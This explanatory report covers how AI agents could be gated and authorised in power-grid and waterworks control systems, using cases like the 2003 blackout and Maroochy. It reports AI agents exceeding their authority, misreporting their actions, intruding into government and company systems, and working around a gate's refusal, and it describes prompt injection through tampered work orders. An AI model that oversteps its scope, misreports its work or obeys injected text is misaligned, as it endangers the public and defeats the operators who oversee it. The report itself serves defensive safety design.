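# Autonomous AI actions in power and water control systems: signed authorisation, gates and the safety case

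## How commands reach pumps, valves and breakers

Power and water utilities run their generators, breakers, pumps and valves through operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Conventional software already issues many of the commands in these systems. Companies are now beginning to connect OT to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and issue actions. Earlier AI tools only gave advice. Companies that connect agents need a way to limit each one to actions that an authorised person has allowed. These limits depend on the route a command takes to the equipment, because every safeguard has to sit somewhere along it.

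The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the control loop, the basic unit of OT. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target called the set point, and an actuator (a valve, breaker or motor) changes the process. The controller is a small industrial computer at the plant, either a programmable logic controller (PLC) or a remote terminal unit (RTU). For most purposes here, the two do the same job. Where the equipment is far apart, a control room reads its measurements and sends it commands through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system.

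### Opening a breaker

A breaker is a switch that can interrupt the current in a power line. Suppose a maintenance crew needs a line dead, so an operator in the control room has to open the breaker at one end.

The operator commands a breaker from a screen in two steps. The first message selects the breaker and the second operates it, so a single slip does not cut off a line. *As-Build Equipment Installation/Commissioning*, an undated description of how to bring a new breaker into service over SCADA, makes the network operator responsible for this "select-before-operate" step. The command goes from the screen to the SCADA server and then to a front-end processor, the computer that handles the long-distance links. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) describes a model control centre that serves seven remote substations and sends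 orders to switches and transformer taps through the same chain.

At the substation, the command reaches the RTU. In the scenarios behind *Sherlock* (2025), a dataset for research on detecting intruders in power-grid networks, the RTU verifies each command, carries it out and sends back an acknowledgement. If the command is invalid or impossible, the RTU sends a refusal instead. The RTU checks only for these two problems, so an order to open a working breaker can pass even when the line behind that breaker is the only one feeding a hospital.

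In a modern digital substation, a command has slightly further to travel. *RTS-ABAC* (2026), an access-control scheme for such substations, follows the international standard IEC 61850, which divides the equipment into station, bay and process levels and uses a fast message format called GOOSE for trips and interlocking signals. The simulated breaker in *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025) can receive a GOOSE trip message from a protection and control device and publish its own status as GOOSE messages.

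The result then has to get back to the control centre. In *Sherlock*, the RTU reports a breaker's position whenever it changes and sends voltages and currents at regular intervals. In other systems, the control centre requests readings at set intervals. NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples, so some of the numbers on an operator's screen may be a minute old.

An acknowledgement is also weaker evidence than a position report. S&C's manual *VISTA DNP Points List and Implementation* gives each switch one status bit for "open" and another for "closed". A control room that reads both can detect a switch stuck half-way or a failed contact, because the two bits then show the same value. A crew on site can also set the remote/local switch on the front of the equipment to local, which blocks operation from the control room's SCADA master station, including by any agent that works through it.

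### Changing a chemical dose

The waterworks command is of a different kind. Suppose the water leaving the works should carry slightly more chlorine. The operator does not speed up the dosing pump. She types in a new set point, the control server passes it to the PLC, and the PLC does the rest: it reads the chlorine analyser, compares the reading with the new target and adjusts the pump until the two agree. The analyser's reading returns through the PLC to the server and the screen. NIST names water treatment among the industries that work like this, with a supervisory computer that sends set points to local controllers and requests data from them. (On a single site engineers often call the whole arrangement a distributed control system, but the command takes much the same path.)

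A breaker command is finished once the breaker has moved, but a set point stays in force, and the control loop keeps issuing pump commands to meet it until somebody changes the set point. If the set point is wrong, a loop that is working correctly will bring the water to the wrong dose and hold it there. Delay makes this harder to notice, since the water has to flow from the dosing point to the analyser before any effect shows. An operator who raises the set point again before then may overshoot. Loops can also be nested, so that what one loop measures determines the set point of another, and changing one number may then move several pieces of equipment.

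### Control without approval of each command

Much of the power grid, like the dosing pump, runs without a person approving each adjustment. The largest example is automatic generation control (AGC), which adjusts generators to keep supply matched to demand. It uses two measurements. The first is the grid's frequency, nominally 60 hertz in North America, which falls when demand exceeds supply. The second is the flow of power to and from neighbouring areas, which should match what the areas have bought and sold.

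NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, shows how AGC combines the two into one number in megawatts, the area control error (ACE):

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency) − meter correction

B is the area's "frequency bias", a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz that expresses how much the area must help when frequency drifts. In NERC's worked example, an area with a bias of −50 is buying 300 MW, but 310 MW is flowing in, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. Inflow counts as negative, so the first term is −310 + 300 = −10 MW. The second term adds 10 × 50 × 0.01 = 5 MW, and the meter correction is zero. The result is −5 MW, so the area should be generating 5 MW more. AGC software then adjusts generators to reduce the error.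 Some systems send pulses that mean "raise" or "lower", and others send new set points in megawatts.

At PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, the signal goes first to the companies that own the generators, which convert it into signals for individual units, according to PJM's *Manual 12* (2024). PJM's dispatchers choose the control mode, switch to another frequency source if the first one fails, and can add a manual correction to the ACE. They do not sign off each signal, and could not, because NERC's *Balancing Authority Control* standard requires the control system to gather the data for ACE at least every six seconds, or at least 14,400 times a day.

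Protection relays leave even less opportunity for approval. A relay watches the current, voltage or frequency at one point and trips a breaker when the value crosses a limit. NIST notes that devices of this kind usually have local programming that lets them act without direct instructions from the control centre.

| What happens | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A governor corrects a generator's output when frequency changes | Milliseconds to seconds | NERC |
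| An under-frequency relay disconnects customers chosen beforehand | Fractions of a second to seconds | NERC |
| A command message subject to access control crosses a digital substation | At most 0.5, 1 or 10 seconds, by performance class | *RTS-ABAC* |
| SCADA collects the data that AGC needs | Every 2 to 6 seconds | NERC |
| A control loop, such as a dosing loop, completes one cycle | Milliseconds to minutes | NIST |
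| PJM recalculates how much each generator should produce | Every 5 minutes | PJM |

These times limit where an extra check can go. A command to open a breaker for maintenance can wait a fraction of a second while a computer verifies a signature, and much longer for a person, because the person decides before the message is sent. A relay's trip can't wait for a signature check or a person's decision.

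Utilities accept this kind of automation because engineers settled its inputs, outputs and limits in advance. The dosing loop reads one analyser and drives one pump, and engineers know the pump's top speed. AGC reads frequency and power flows and can only raise or lower the output of the generators assigned to it. In effect, people approved all these commands at once when they designed and commissioned the system. Fixed automation still fails, for instance when an analyser drifts, but engineers can list most of the ways it can fail and test for them.

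### Where an agent could be attached

Engineers commonly sort industrial systems into the levels of the Purdue model. Level 0 contains field devices such as breakers, dosing pumps and chlorine analysers. PLCs and RTUs are at level 1, SCADA and the operators' screens are at level 2, and site-wide systems such as the archive of past measurements are at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

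The level at which an agent connects largely determines what it can do. On the business network, it works with data exported from the plant and cannot move a breaker unless somebody builds a connection back to the plant. At level 3, it can show recommendations to operators. At level 2, it can do what an operator does, including issuing both commands traced above. With write access at level 1, it could change the controller's logic, including some of the limits that would otherwise constrain a bad command from level 2.

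Large language models, the text-producing systems behind most current agents, typically stay on levels 4 and 5, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies. Simpler predictive models already run on lower levels, including small ones on some PLCs. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) likewise places most industrial agents in an early phase, in which the agent monitors and flags issues and a human decides. It describes agents that rewrite control logic while it is running, with no human involved, as a longer-term prospect. Krans and Idzikowski work for an engineering firm and give no count of deployments, so this is more informed opinion than measurement. They also write that engineers and operators are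 trying out AI tools on their own, often without a clear organisational framework. If so, a utility's official list of its agents may be incomplete.

### What a language model changes

An agent at level 2 of the waterworks might be told to keep the water within its limits and spend less on chemicals. A dosing loop controls only the speed of the pump, but the agent might lower the chlorine target, change the flow through the works, bring another pump into service, or raise the threshold of an alarm that keeps going off. Some of these actions are sensible and one is dangerous, and quite possibly no engineer listed them all before the agent went live.

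An agent may also respond differently to the same input because, as CISA explains, developers usually build randomness into language models. They can reduce the randomness, but a small change in the wording of the input may still change the answer. Passing an acceptance test once is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a relay, which will keep tripping at its tested threshold unless it breaks or somebody alters its settings.

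An agent also takes in more kinds of input than the dosing loop. The loop takes in a number, which can be wrong but cannot contain an instruction, while an agent may take in shift logs, work orders, suppliers' manuals and e-mails. A log entry that warns "analyser reads high" may date from before the last repair. An attacker may plant a sentence in a document, hoping the agent will treat it as an order, which is known as prompt injection. Even without an attacker, a language model can produce a plausible reading that no instrument took.

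The difficulty comes from an agent's open-ended choice of action, not from AI as such, and it grows with the number of things the agent can act on. A small trained model on a PLC that classifies vibration readings as normal or abnormal has fixed inputs and a single output, so engineers can bound its effects much as they would a relay's.

### The checks between a proposal and the equipment

If engineers cannot fix an agent's behaviour in advance, they have to put the limits outside the agent. A few terms help explain how.

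A *proposal* is an action that an agent has requested but that has not yet gone to the equipment. The agent's *scope* is the equipment, actions, limits and period for which somebody has given it authority. For example, it may be allowed to adjust one dosing loop, with set points between two stated values, until the end of the shift. A *gate* is a component outside the agent that every proposal must pass before it can reach the equipment. If the agent holds an operator's password, or can reach the RTU over the network, it can bypass the gate. Equipment downstream will often not detect this because, as Krans and Idzikowski point out, older OT hardware has limited authentication and no encryption.

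Once somebody has set the scope, a proposal meets the safeguards in this order:

1. **Signed authorisation.** A cryptographically signed record permits a stated action or range of actions, for a stated time and under stated conditions. A gate refuses any proposal that no such record covers.
2. **Consequence check.** A second gate computes the physical state that the command would produce and refuses the command if that state breaks a limit.
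3. **Human approval.** A named, authorised person decides whether to release this particular proposal.
4. **Protection layers.** Relays, interlocks and similar devices act on the condition of the plant, independently of the agent and its gates.
5. **Fallback control.** Conventional automation or manual operation takes over when somebody stops the agent or no longer trusts it.

A valid signature is not enough to make a command safe. An agent may hold a valid authorisation to switch the breaker that feeds a hospital, and the remote terminal unit (RTU) will accept the command as well formed. Only a consequence check or an operator who knows the network would reveal that the hospital would lose its supply.

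A utility also has to show that the safeguards together are good enough. It does so in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The case applies only to that use and setting, so a safety case for an agent that trims a chlorine set point within a narrow band does not justify letting the same agent open breakers.

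## The failures that gates are meant to prevent

A gate can block a proposal only if it has the information needed to detect what is wrong with it, so a utility has to know which failures it expects each gate to stop. The important failures are a valid command with an unsafe physical effect, a sensible command based on false information about the plant, an action outside the agent's scope, an agent misled by text it has read, a command from someone without authority, and separate choices by several actors that together harm the system.

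These failures can overlap. A planted sentence in a work order may lead an agent to open a breaker outside its scope and overload a line. Several of the cases below involve no AI, because utilities have long experience with human error and faulty software but very little with agents.

### A valid command with an unsafe effect

Suppose two parallel lines each carry 100 MW into a town, and each can safely carry 150 MW. An agent proposes to open the breaker on one line so that a crew can work on that line. The breaker exists and works, so the RTU accepts the command. The other line then has to carry all 200 MW, its relay trips, and the town loses power. The same command would do no harm at three in the morning, when the town draws only 120 MW.

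The command is the same in both cases, but its safety depends on the state of the network at that moment, so a list of permitted commands drawn up in advance cannot settle the question. A fixed limit in the PLC helps more with a chemical dose than with a breaker command, because some doses are wrong under any conditions, while a breaker command contains no number to limit. At the Oldsmar waterworks in Florida in 2021, it was an operator who noticed a dangerous set point and reversed it.

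The investigation of the North American blackout of August 2003 found an example of this dependence. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), a 597 MW generating unit called Eastlake 5, on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, stopped at 13:31. At 15:05 a major transmission line, Harding-Chamberlin, failed. The investigators simulated the network just after the line failed and found that some further single failures would push other lines past their emergency ratings. When they repeated the simulation with Eastlake 5 in service and the line still out, none of those overloads occurred.

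Contact with a tree disconnected the Harding-Chamberlin line, but an operator's command to open the line would have left the same remaining lines to carry the load. The network could have withstood the loss of the line if the Eastlake 5 generating unit had been running. Grid operators try to keep the network able to continue running after losing any one element, which they call N-1 security. FirstEnergy, the utility that ran this part of the Ohio grid, did not recalculate whether the network was still N-1 secure after either loss, and did not routinely do so. A consequence check makes a similar calculation for each proposed command.

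### A sensible command based on a false picture

The same blackout is also the best-documented case of people running a grid on out-of-date information. It affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, across eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

FirstEnergy's control room relied on an energy management system, which combines SCADA with alarms and other tools. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing an event. New data piled up until the program's input buffer overflowed, and from then on the operators received no alarms. The rest of the system generally kept collecting valid measurements and could still send commands. Operators could have found the correct readings by searching screen by screen, but they had no reason to do so.

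At 14:41 the main server running the alarm program failed. Its software moved automatically to a backup server, but the stalled alarm program moved too and caused the backup to fail 13 minutes later. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two or more safeguards. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds. The pens on the paper charts kept drawing the last valid value as a flat line, which looks much like a steady reading.

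The servers paged the company's IT staff, who restarted the main one at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every process running, so they assumed the problem was solved, but the alarm program was still frozen. They did not check with the control room, and no operator told them that the alarms were not working until 15:42. By then the operators had worked without alarms for almost an hour and a half, and for more than an hour of that time no one in the control room had realised that the computers were at fault.

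FirstEnergy lost three major lines in that time, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, and each failed because it touched an overgrown tree. At 14:32, before the first of these failures, a neighbouring utility, AEP, had rung about a line that had tripped and reconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. The regional coordinator might have caught the problem, but its analysis tools were effectively out of service from 12:15 until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

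NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the Northeast blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do, and rejects explanations of the form "the alarm processor failed". The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also lists untrimmed trees and a poor understanding of the system among the causes. The alarm failure, a software fault, explains why the operators did not react while they still could.

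An agent working from the same alarms and screens would have had the same wrong data, and so would its gates. A consequence check that still counted the Harding-Chamberlin line as in service would have calculated the wrong flows and could have passed a command that overloaded another line. A person approving the command from the same screen would have had no better information. It helps to have a second source that does not share the fault, such as a neighbour's measurements, a reading taken on site, or an alarm that sounds when the alarm system itself stops. FirstEnergy's system had no such alarm. Fixed automation also fails when its readings are wrong. In 2005 the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri overflowed and broke open because its level instruments read too low while the pumps were filling it.

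The operators' main failure in 2003 was that they did nothing. Gates check only proposed actions, so they can't catch an agent that proposes nothing while the network deteriorates. Some other part of the system has to respond to inaction.

### An action outside the agent's scope

An agent with accurate readings may propose an action that is physically harmless but that nobody authorised it to take. Suppose a waterworks agent with authority over one dosing loop finds that it could meet its target more cheaply by slowing another team's pump. If it does so, the pressure stays within limits and no alarm sounds. But the other team may have started the pump for a reason that isn't in the agent's data, and that team doesn't know the pump has slowed.

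In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed a good deal of evidence that agents exceed their authority. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended in internal tests to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also misreported what it had done. A utility could not rely on such an agent's own reports and would need a record kept by the gate or the controller.

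Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) describes a trade-off behind this result. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it remains difficult to balance staying within scope against pushing through obstacles. A gate's refusal is also an obstacle, and a more persistent agent may respond to it by looking for another way to reach the same result, so the gate has to cover every route to the equipment.

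Other disclosures concerned actions on real systems. Conger, Swanson and Kang, in *OpenAI's systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* (2026), reported that OpenAI's agents had interacted in unauthorised ways with the websites of US government departments. OpenAI found some of these incidents while reviewing earlier intrusions into an Australian government health site and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In every case the developers learned what their agents had done only afterwards. The delay for the Australian site was about two months, from June to August, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* (2026). The same article says that Anthropic, Meta and Google have also reported incidents. In Anthropic's incidents, its models entered three companies' systems without instruction, according to KTVU's *AI models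 breaking into companies without human instruction raises alarm* (2026).

On 20 September OpenAI noticed a problem much sooner. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) says that a different model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A dosing loop in a waterworks could hold a wrong set point for all of that time, and a breaker opens within seconds of a command. Monitoring helps a utility find out what happened, but the utility also needs something that can refuse an action before it reaches the equipment.

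The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published one of the few counts of unauthorised actions by AI agents. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* (2026) reports that agents took such actions in the real world in 10 of the institute's 122 test runs in July. The institute found no resulting harm. It had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the most the agents could do, so the result is not a failure rate for products in use, and especially not for an agent behind a gate. It does show that agents can exceed their instructions without an attacker prompting them. The article also describes voluntary guidance published on 16 October by NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency, which uses the term "control incident" for such an event when the agent is highly capable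 and the breach is significant.

Newer models have not reliably been better in this respect. Digital Trends describes GPT-6.1 Astra as better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. According to Mint, the AI Security Institute found that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. A utility's test results for an agent may no longer apply after the supplier replaces the underlying model.

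None of these accounts lists a power or water control system among the systems the agents reached. The closest case concerns a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey region of Mexico. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* (2026) reports a finding by the security firm Dragos that unidentified attackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. One of the models identified a system connected to the utility's OT as a promising target. The attackers failed to get in, and Dragos found no evidence that they had compromised any operational equipment. People directed the campaign, so it is a case of misuse rather than of an agent exceeding the scope a utility had given it.

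The 2026 disclosures support the conclusion that capable agents sometimes act outside their authority and that their developers have not yet trained this out of them. How often an agent would exceed its authority while running a dosing loop under close limits is unknown.

### An agent misled by text it has read

A language model receives its standing instructions, the operator's request and the contents of any document it opens as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give some parts of that sequence priority over others, but this learned tendency can fail. A sentence in a supplier's manual can therefore affect the agent in the same way as one from the shift supervisor, a weakness that prompt injection exploits.

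Prompt injection can be direct, where an attacker writes to the agent, or indirect, where the attacker puts text somewhere the agent will read it later, such as a maintenance ticket, a note attached to an alarm, or a vendor's document. The indirect form is probably the greater worry in a control room, because few outsiders can type to the agent but many can send the utility a document. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a tampered work order containing an instruction for an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code.

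One defence is to filter incoming text for suspicious phrases. This can stop crude attempts, but an attacker can reword the instruction, and one that reads like an ordinary work order may contain no suspicious phrases. A gate avoids this problem because it checks the action, not the text that led to it. The signed authorisation does not cover the command if the line is outside the agent's scope, and a consequence check with accurate data blocks the command if opening the line would overload another.

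An action can be within scope and physically safe but still unwanted. Suppose an agent may set a chlorine target anywhere between two values, and a planted note leads it to hold the target at the bottom of the range for a month. Each proposal is valid and no limit is broken, but the works loses the margin above the minimum that its operators normally keep. A person might catch this by asking why the target has moved. But if the approver reads only a summary the agent wrote, the note may have influenced that too, so the approver needs to see the original document and who supplied it.

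Even accurate, up-to-date text can mislead an agent without any attacker being involved. A manual may give a dose per 1,000 US gallons, and an agent that reads it as a dose per 1,000 litres will request nearly four times the correct dose. Screening for malicious text will not catch this error, because the manual contains nothing malicious.

### A command from someone without authority

In early 2000, the sewerage system of Maroochy Shire, a district of about 120,000 people north of Brisbane in Australia, began to develop faults. Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and the computer lost contact with pumping stations. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008) reports that about 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Marine life died, a creek turned black, and residents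 found the smell unbearable.

The commands came from a man who had supervised work on the control system for the contractor that installed it. He had resigned in December 1999, and the council had then refused him a job. A court sentenced him to two years in prison and ordered him to pay the council for the clean-up.

Staff were slow to suspect a person. The engineer in charge later said that it was easier at first to blame installation errors. The staff reinstalled all the software, but the settings kept changing. CyOTE (2025), a series of case studies from Idaho National Laboratory, records that the contractor eventually attributed many of the faults to an insider rather than to failing equipment. The faults for which the court convicted the insider ran from February until the police arrested him on 23 April. During that time, technicians had to travel round the system correcting the affected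 stations.

The pumping stations carried out commands that the control centre might have sent, but they had no adequate way to check who had sent them. A signature check provides one, as long as someone revokes the signing key when its holder leaves. Otherwise a former supervisor's commands would still carry a valid signature. The same problem arises with an agent, which may keep running after the contract that justified it has ended or the manager who approved it has moved on. Its authority therefore needs an end date and a quick way to cancel it.

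A signature check would do little to stop an insider who still holds a valid key. If the Maroochy attacker had kept his job, the attack would have been harder to prevent, and a utility would have had to rely on limits to what any single key can authorise, or on a second person's approval.

KTVU relays 2026 reports of possible intrusions at about 30 water facilities in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, mostly in small communities. The cybersecurity expert it interviewed said that nobody had poisoned the water, and that water systems are easy targets because they receive less money for security than banks do.

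### Separate choices that harm the system together

Two pumping stations draw on the same water main, which can supply 100 litres a second. Each station has its own agent, which is authorised to draw up to 60. Both agents start their pumps at 2 a.m. because electricity is cheapest then. Each stays within its limit, but together they try to draw 120 litres a second, and the pressure drops for everyone else on the main.

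Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, studied a more abstract version of this problem for RAND, an American research organisation. They adapted an existing model of an electricity grid in which generating companies choose how much power to produce and "load aggregators", which supply groups of consumers, choose how much to take. The model scores the whole system by its welfare:

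welfare = benefit of consumption − cost of generation − λ × |mismatch between supply and demand|

The constant λ is large, so a mismatch costs everyone heavily. In each round, the program picks one company at random to revise its choice. Some companies lose their communications at random and have to keep the choice they made before. The others choose each action *a* with a probability that depends on its payoff *u(a)*:

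Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / sum of exp(T × u(a′)) over all available actions a′

A company picks its best action more reliably as T rises, but it can still pick bad actions at any T. For example, if T is 1 and three actions have payoffs of 0, −1 and −5, the company picks them about 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the time.

RAND's team modelled AI as a wider choice of actions. Companies with AI could choose any possible action, while the rest could choose only actions close to their current one. The team varied the number of companies with AI from one generator and one aggregator to twelve of each, and simulated each arrangement in 50 runs of 1,000 rounds each.

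With few adopters, welfare rose to near 0, the highest level the model reached, and generally stayed there. Welfare rose faster when there were many adopters, but more of the runs then fell towards a far worse state, at about −4.5 million. In the team's runs of the original model, no run that settled in that state recovered.

The wide choice of actions seems to be the reason. A company that can take any action will occasionally take a very bad one, and the next company to move may not be able to make up for it. For example, a generator has a limited ability to correct an aggregator's error. When companies choose from a short list, their mistakes are small enough that the next company can usually correct them. The team also tested using AI to make decisions faster, lose fewer communications and select the best action more reliably. None of these uses sent the system to the worse state.

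When the team confined AI users to nearby actions too, the system settled at about −970,000, much better than −4.5 million but far worse than the roughly −15,000 it averaged with one or three AI users of each type. Limiting an agent's scope can therefore reduce performance somewhat, and the team did not find the best limit.

The result is suggestive at most. Tapia and colleagues published it in a working paper without formal peer review, and they could not fully reproduce the results of the model they started from. They represent AI as a longer list of options, not as a language model. Their simulated grid has no line overloads or cascading failures, so the worse state is a low score rather than a blackout. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the drift begins at six adopters of each type or only above that. RAND's summary for general readers adds that operators without AI "struggled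 to make sense" of the others' moves, but Tapia and colleagues did not model such confusion, and they credit the companies without AI with steadying the system.

Even so, a gate that checks each pumping station's agent only against that station's limits will pass both proposals. To catch the conflict, a gate needs data on the state of the shared main and the other agent's pending proposals. Otherwise, the utility has to divide the 100 litres a second between the stations beforehand.

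### Why small error rates matter

An agent that is wrong once in a thousand actions may seem reliable enough to work without gates. Whether it is depends on how many actions it takes. If each action has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that one action is right is 1 − p. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of *n* actions are right is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so:

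chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of error on each action, and errors are independent, its chance of making at least one error is 9.5% over 100 actions and 63% over 1,000. An agent that adjusts a set point every five minutes takes 288 actions a day, so it passes 1,000 on the fourth day and takes about 105,000 in a year. To keep the chance of any error in that year below 1%, its error rate would have to be about one in 10 million actions.

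Not every error does damage, and a gate can stop some of those that would. If a gate misses one wrong action in a hundred, the rate at which errors reach the equipment falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 per action, and the chance of at least one reaching it in 1,000 actions falls from 63% to about 1%. This reduction is the main numerical argument for gates, since it does not require either the agent or the gate to be nearly perfect.

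The argument depends on the gate's mistakes being unrelated to the agent's. If both use the same frozen readings, as FirstEnergy's operators and their charts did, the gate will miss far more than one error in a hundred, and the figure may be close to the original 63%. An agent's own errors may also be related to one another. One misleading log entry can lead it to make the same wrong proposal fifty times in a night. For a given average error rate, such clustering makes an error-free month more likely than the formula suggests, but it also means more errors on the nights when they occur.

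### Which checks can catch which failures

The table assumes that every proposal passes through the gates and that the gates themselves are working.

| Failure | Checks that could catch it | Checks that could not |
|---|---|---|
| A valid command has an unsafe effect | A consequence check with current data; an approver who knows the network; a protection layer, once the limit is close | A format check at the RTU; a signed authorisation that covers the command |
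| A sensible command rests on a false picture | A protection layer with its own sensor; comparison with an independent reading | A signed authorisation; a consequence check or an approver using the same faulty data |
| An agent acts outside its scope | A signed authorisation with narrow terms; an approver who knows those terms | A consequence check or protection layer, if the action is physically harmless |
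| Text misleads an agent | A signed authorisation, if the action is out of scope; a consequence check, if it is unsafe; an approver who reads the original document | A phrase filter, if the wording looks ordinary; an approver who reads only the agent's summary |
| A person without authority sends a command | A signed authorisation, if the utility has withdrawn old keys | A format check at the RTU; a consequence check, if the command stays within physical limits |
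| Several actors harm the system together | A consequence check that covers the shared system and all pending proposals; limits divided among the agents in advance | A separate authorisation for each agent; a consequence check of one site alone |

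## Who may authorise an action, and how much authority AI has been given

A signed authorisation can permit only what the signer has the authority to approve. Utilities already have rules about who may order a breaker opened or change a chemical dose, but those rules were written for orders given by people. Before an AI agent can work under these rules, somebody has to decide which of its actions need a person's approval.

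### Three forms of permission

A utility can give an agent a standing permission to act within fixed limits, approve a whole procedure, or approve each command.

With a standing permission, an engineer sets the limits once and the agent acts within them without asking again. In a power system, an agent might control a battery between charging at 5 MW and discharging at 5 MW. At a waterworks, it might set the chlorine target of one dosing loop between 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre, changing it by at most 0.05 milligrams per litre every half hour.

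The engineer has to check that every permitted value is safe at every flow and in every season, even if the agent holds the worst value until the permission expires, so she doesn't have to predict which value it will choose. Because the size of each step is limited, the agent needs eight steps, and so at least three and a half hours, to cross the whole band, which gives the operators time to react.

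An engineer can do this work for one number, but not for many breakers. Twenty breakers, each open or closed, have more than a million possible combinations (2^20), too many to inspect beforehand, and whether a combination is safe also depends on the load at the time. A utility that wants an agent to switch breakers under a standing permission therefore needs a consequence check, or it has to restrict the agent to a few combinations that engineers have studied.

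When a person approves a whole procedure, she reads the sequence of steps and authorises all of them together. To prepare a power line for maintenance, the sequence might be to move its load to another line, open the breakers at both ends, open the isolators (switches that leave a visible gap), test that the line is dead and connect it to earth. To wash a filter at a waterworks, the agent would close the inlet, drain the filter, blow air through it, pump clean water up through the sand and return the filter to service.

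The approver has to check the order of the steps and the plant's condition at each stage. Halfway through the switching, one line is carrying the load of two, and if another line trips then, the plan may no longer be safe. She also has to decide beforehand what the agent should do if a step fails. If an isolator sticks, the agent may find another that would serve the same purpose, but she approved only the steps in the plan. A careful approver therefore specifies where the agent must stop and wait.

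Approving each command requires less foresight from the operator but more attention. The operator judges a single action, such as opening a particular breaker or switching off a particular dosing pump, against the current state of the plant. If an agent proposed a new chlorine set point every five minutes and the operator spent two minutes on each proposal, approvals would take 9.6 hours a day. The operator would probably stop reading the proposals closely long before that, so this form of permission suits actions that are rare and have large effects.

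One agent can hold all three kinds of permission. It might trim the chlorine target without approval, wash a filter once the shift operator has approved that night's plan, and request approval before it stops a pump.

### The people who hold authority now

On the North American bulk grid (roughly the network at 100 kilovolts and above), system operators hold real-time authority. NERC defines a system operator as someone at a control centre who operates the grid or directs its operation in real time. Its PER-003 standard requires the organisations that run the grid to fill these positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by examination and keep through further training. NERC's standards are mandatory, and a US company that breaks them can be fined.

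NERC's COM-002 standard covers how operators give an "operating instruction", a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of some part of the grid. Discussing possible options does not count. When someone gives an instruction by voice, the recipient repeats it and the issuer confirms or corrects it. If an operator asks for breaker 214 and the recipient hears 241, the repetition reveals the mistake.

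Repeating the order confirms that the recipient understood it, but not that the order was wise. However, the recipient is another trained person and may object. Another NERC standard, TOP-001, requires the recipient to carry out a transmission operator's instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. An RTU cannot make that judgement, so when an agent sends a command directly to an RTU, the utility loses a person who might have refused it, and a gate has to provide that check instead.

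NERC's standards mostly do not cover the lower-voltage lines that feed streets and hospitals, where the utility's own switching rules matter more. A switching order is a written list of steps, which a second qualified person usually checks before anyone starts. The control room releases the steps, and the person at the equipment records when each one is complete. Once the line is dead and earthed, the crew receives a permit to work (usually called a clearance in the US), which identifies the equipment that is safe to touch. Nobody may make the line live again until the person in charge of the crew has handed the permit back.

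A permit therefore takes away authority that the control room normally has. The operator who opened the breaker is not allowed to close it, even if the rest of the network badly needs the line. An agent that works only from voltages and power flows cannot detect the permit. In its data, the line is healthy but out of use, and closing the breaker would be an easy way to relieve an overloaded neighbouring line, though it could kill someone. An agent's scope has to shrink as soon as somebody issues a permit, so the gate needs access to the register of permits as well as to the electrical measurements.

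US states license water operators under guidelines that the Environmental Protection Agency published in 1999. Anyone who makes process control decisions that affect public health through the quality or quantity of water needs a certificate. Choosing a chlorine target is clearly such a decision. A certified operator must also be available on every shift, but "available" can mean reachable by telephone. Many small works run through the night with nobody on site, so their operators already give the dosing loop something like a standing permission.

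### Whether an agent can hold authority of its own

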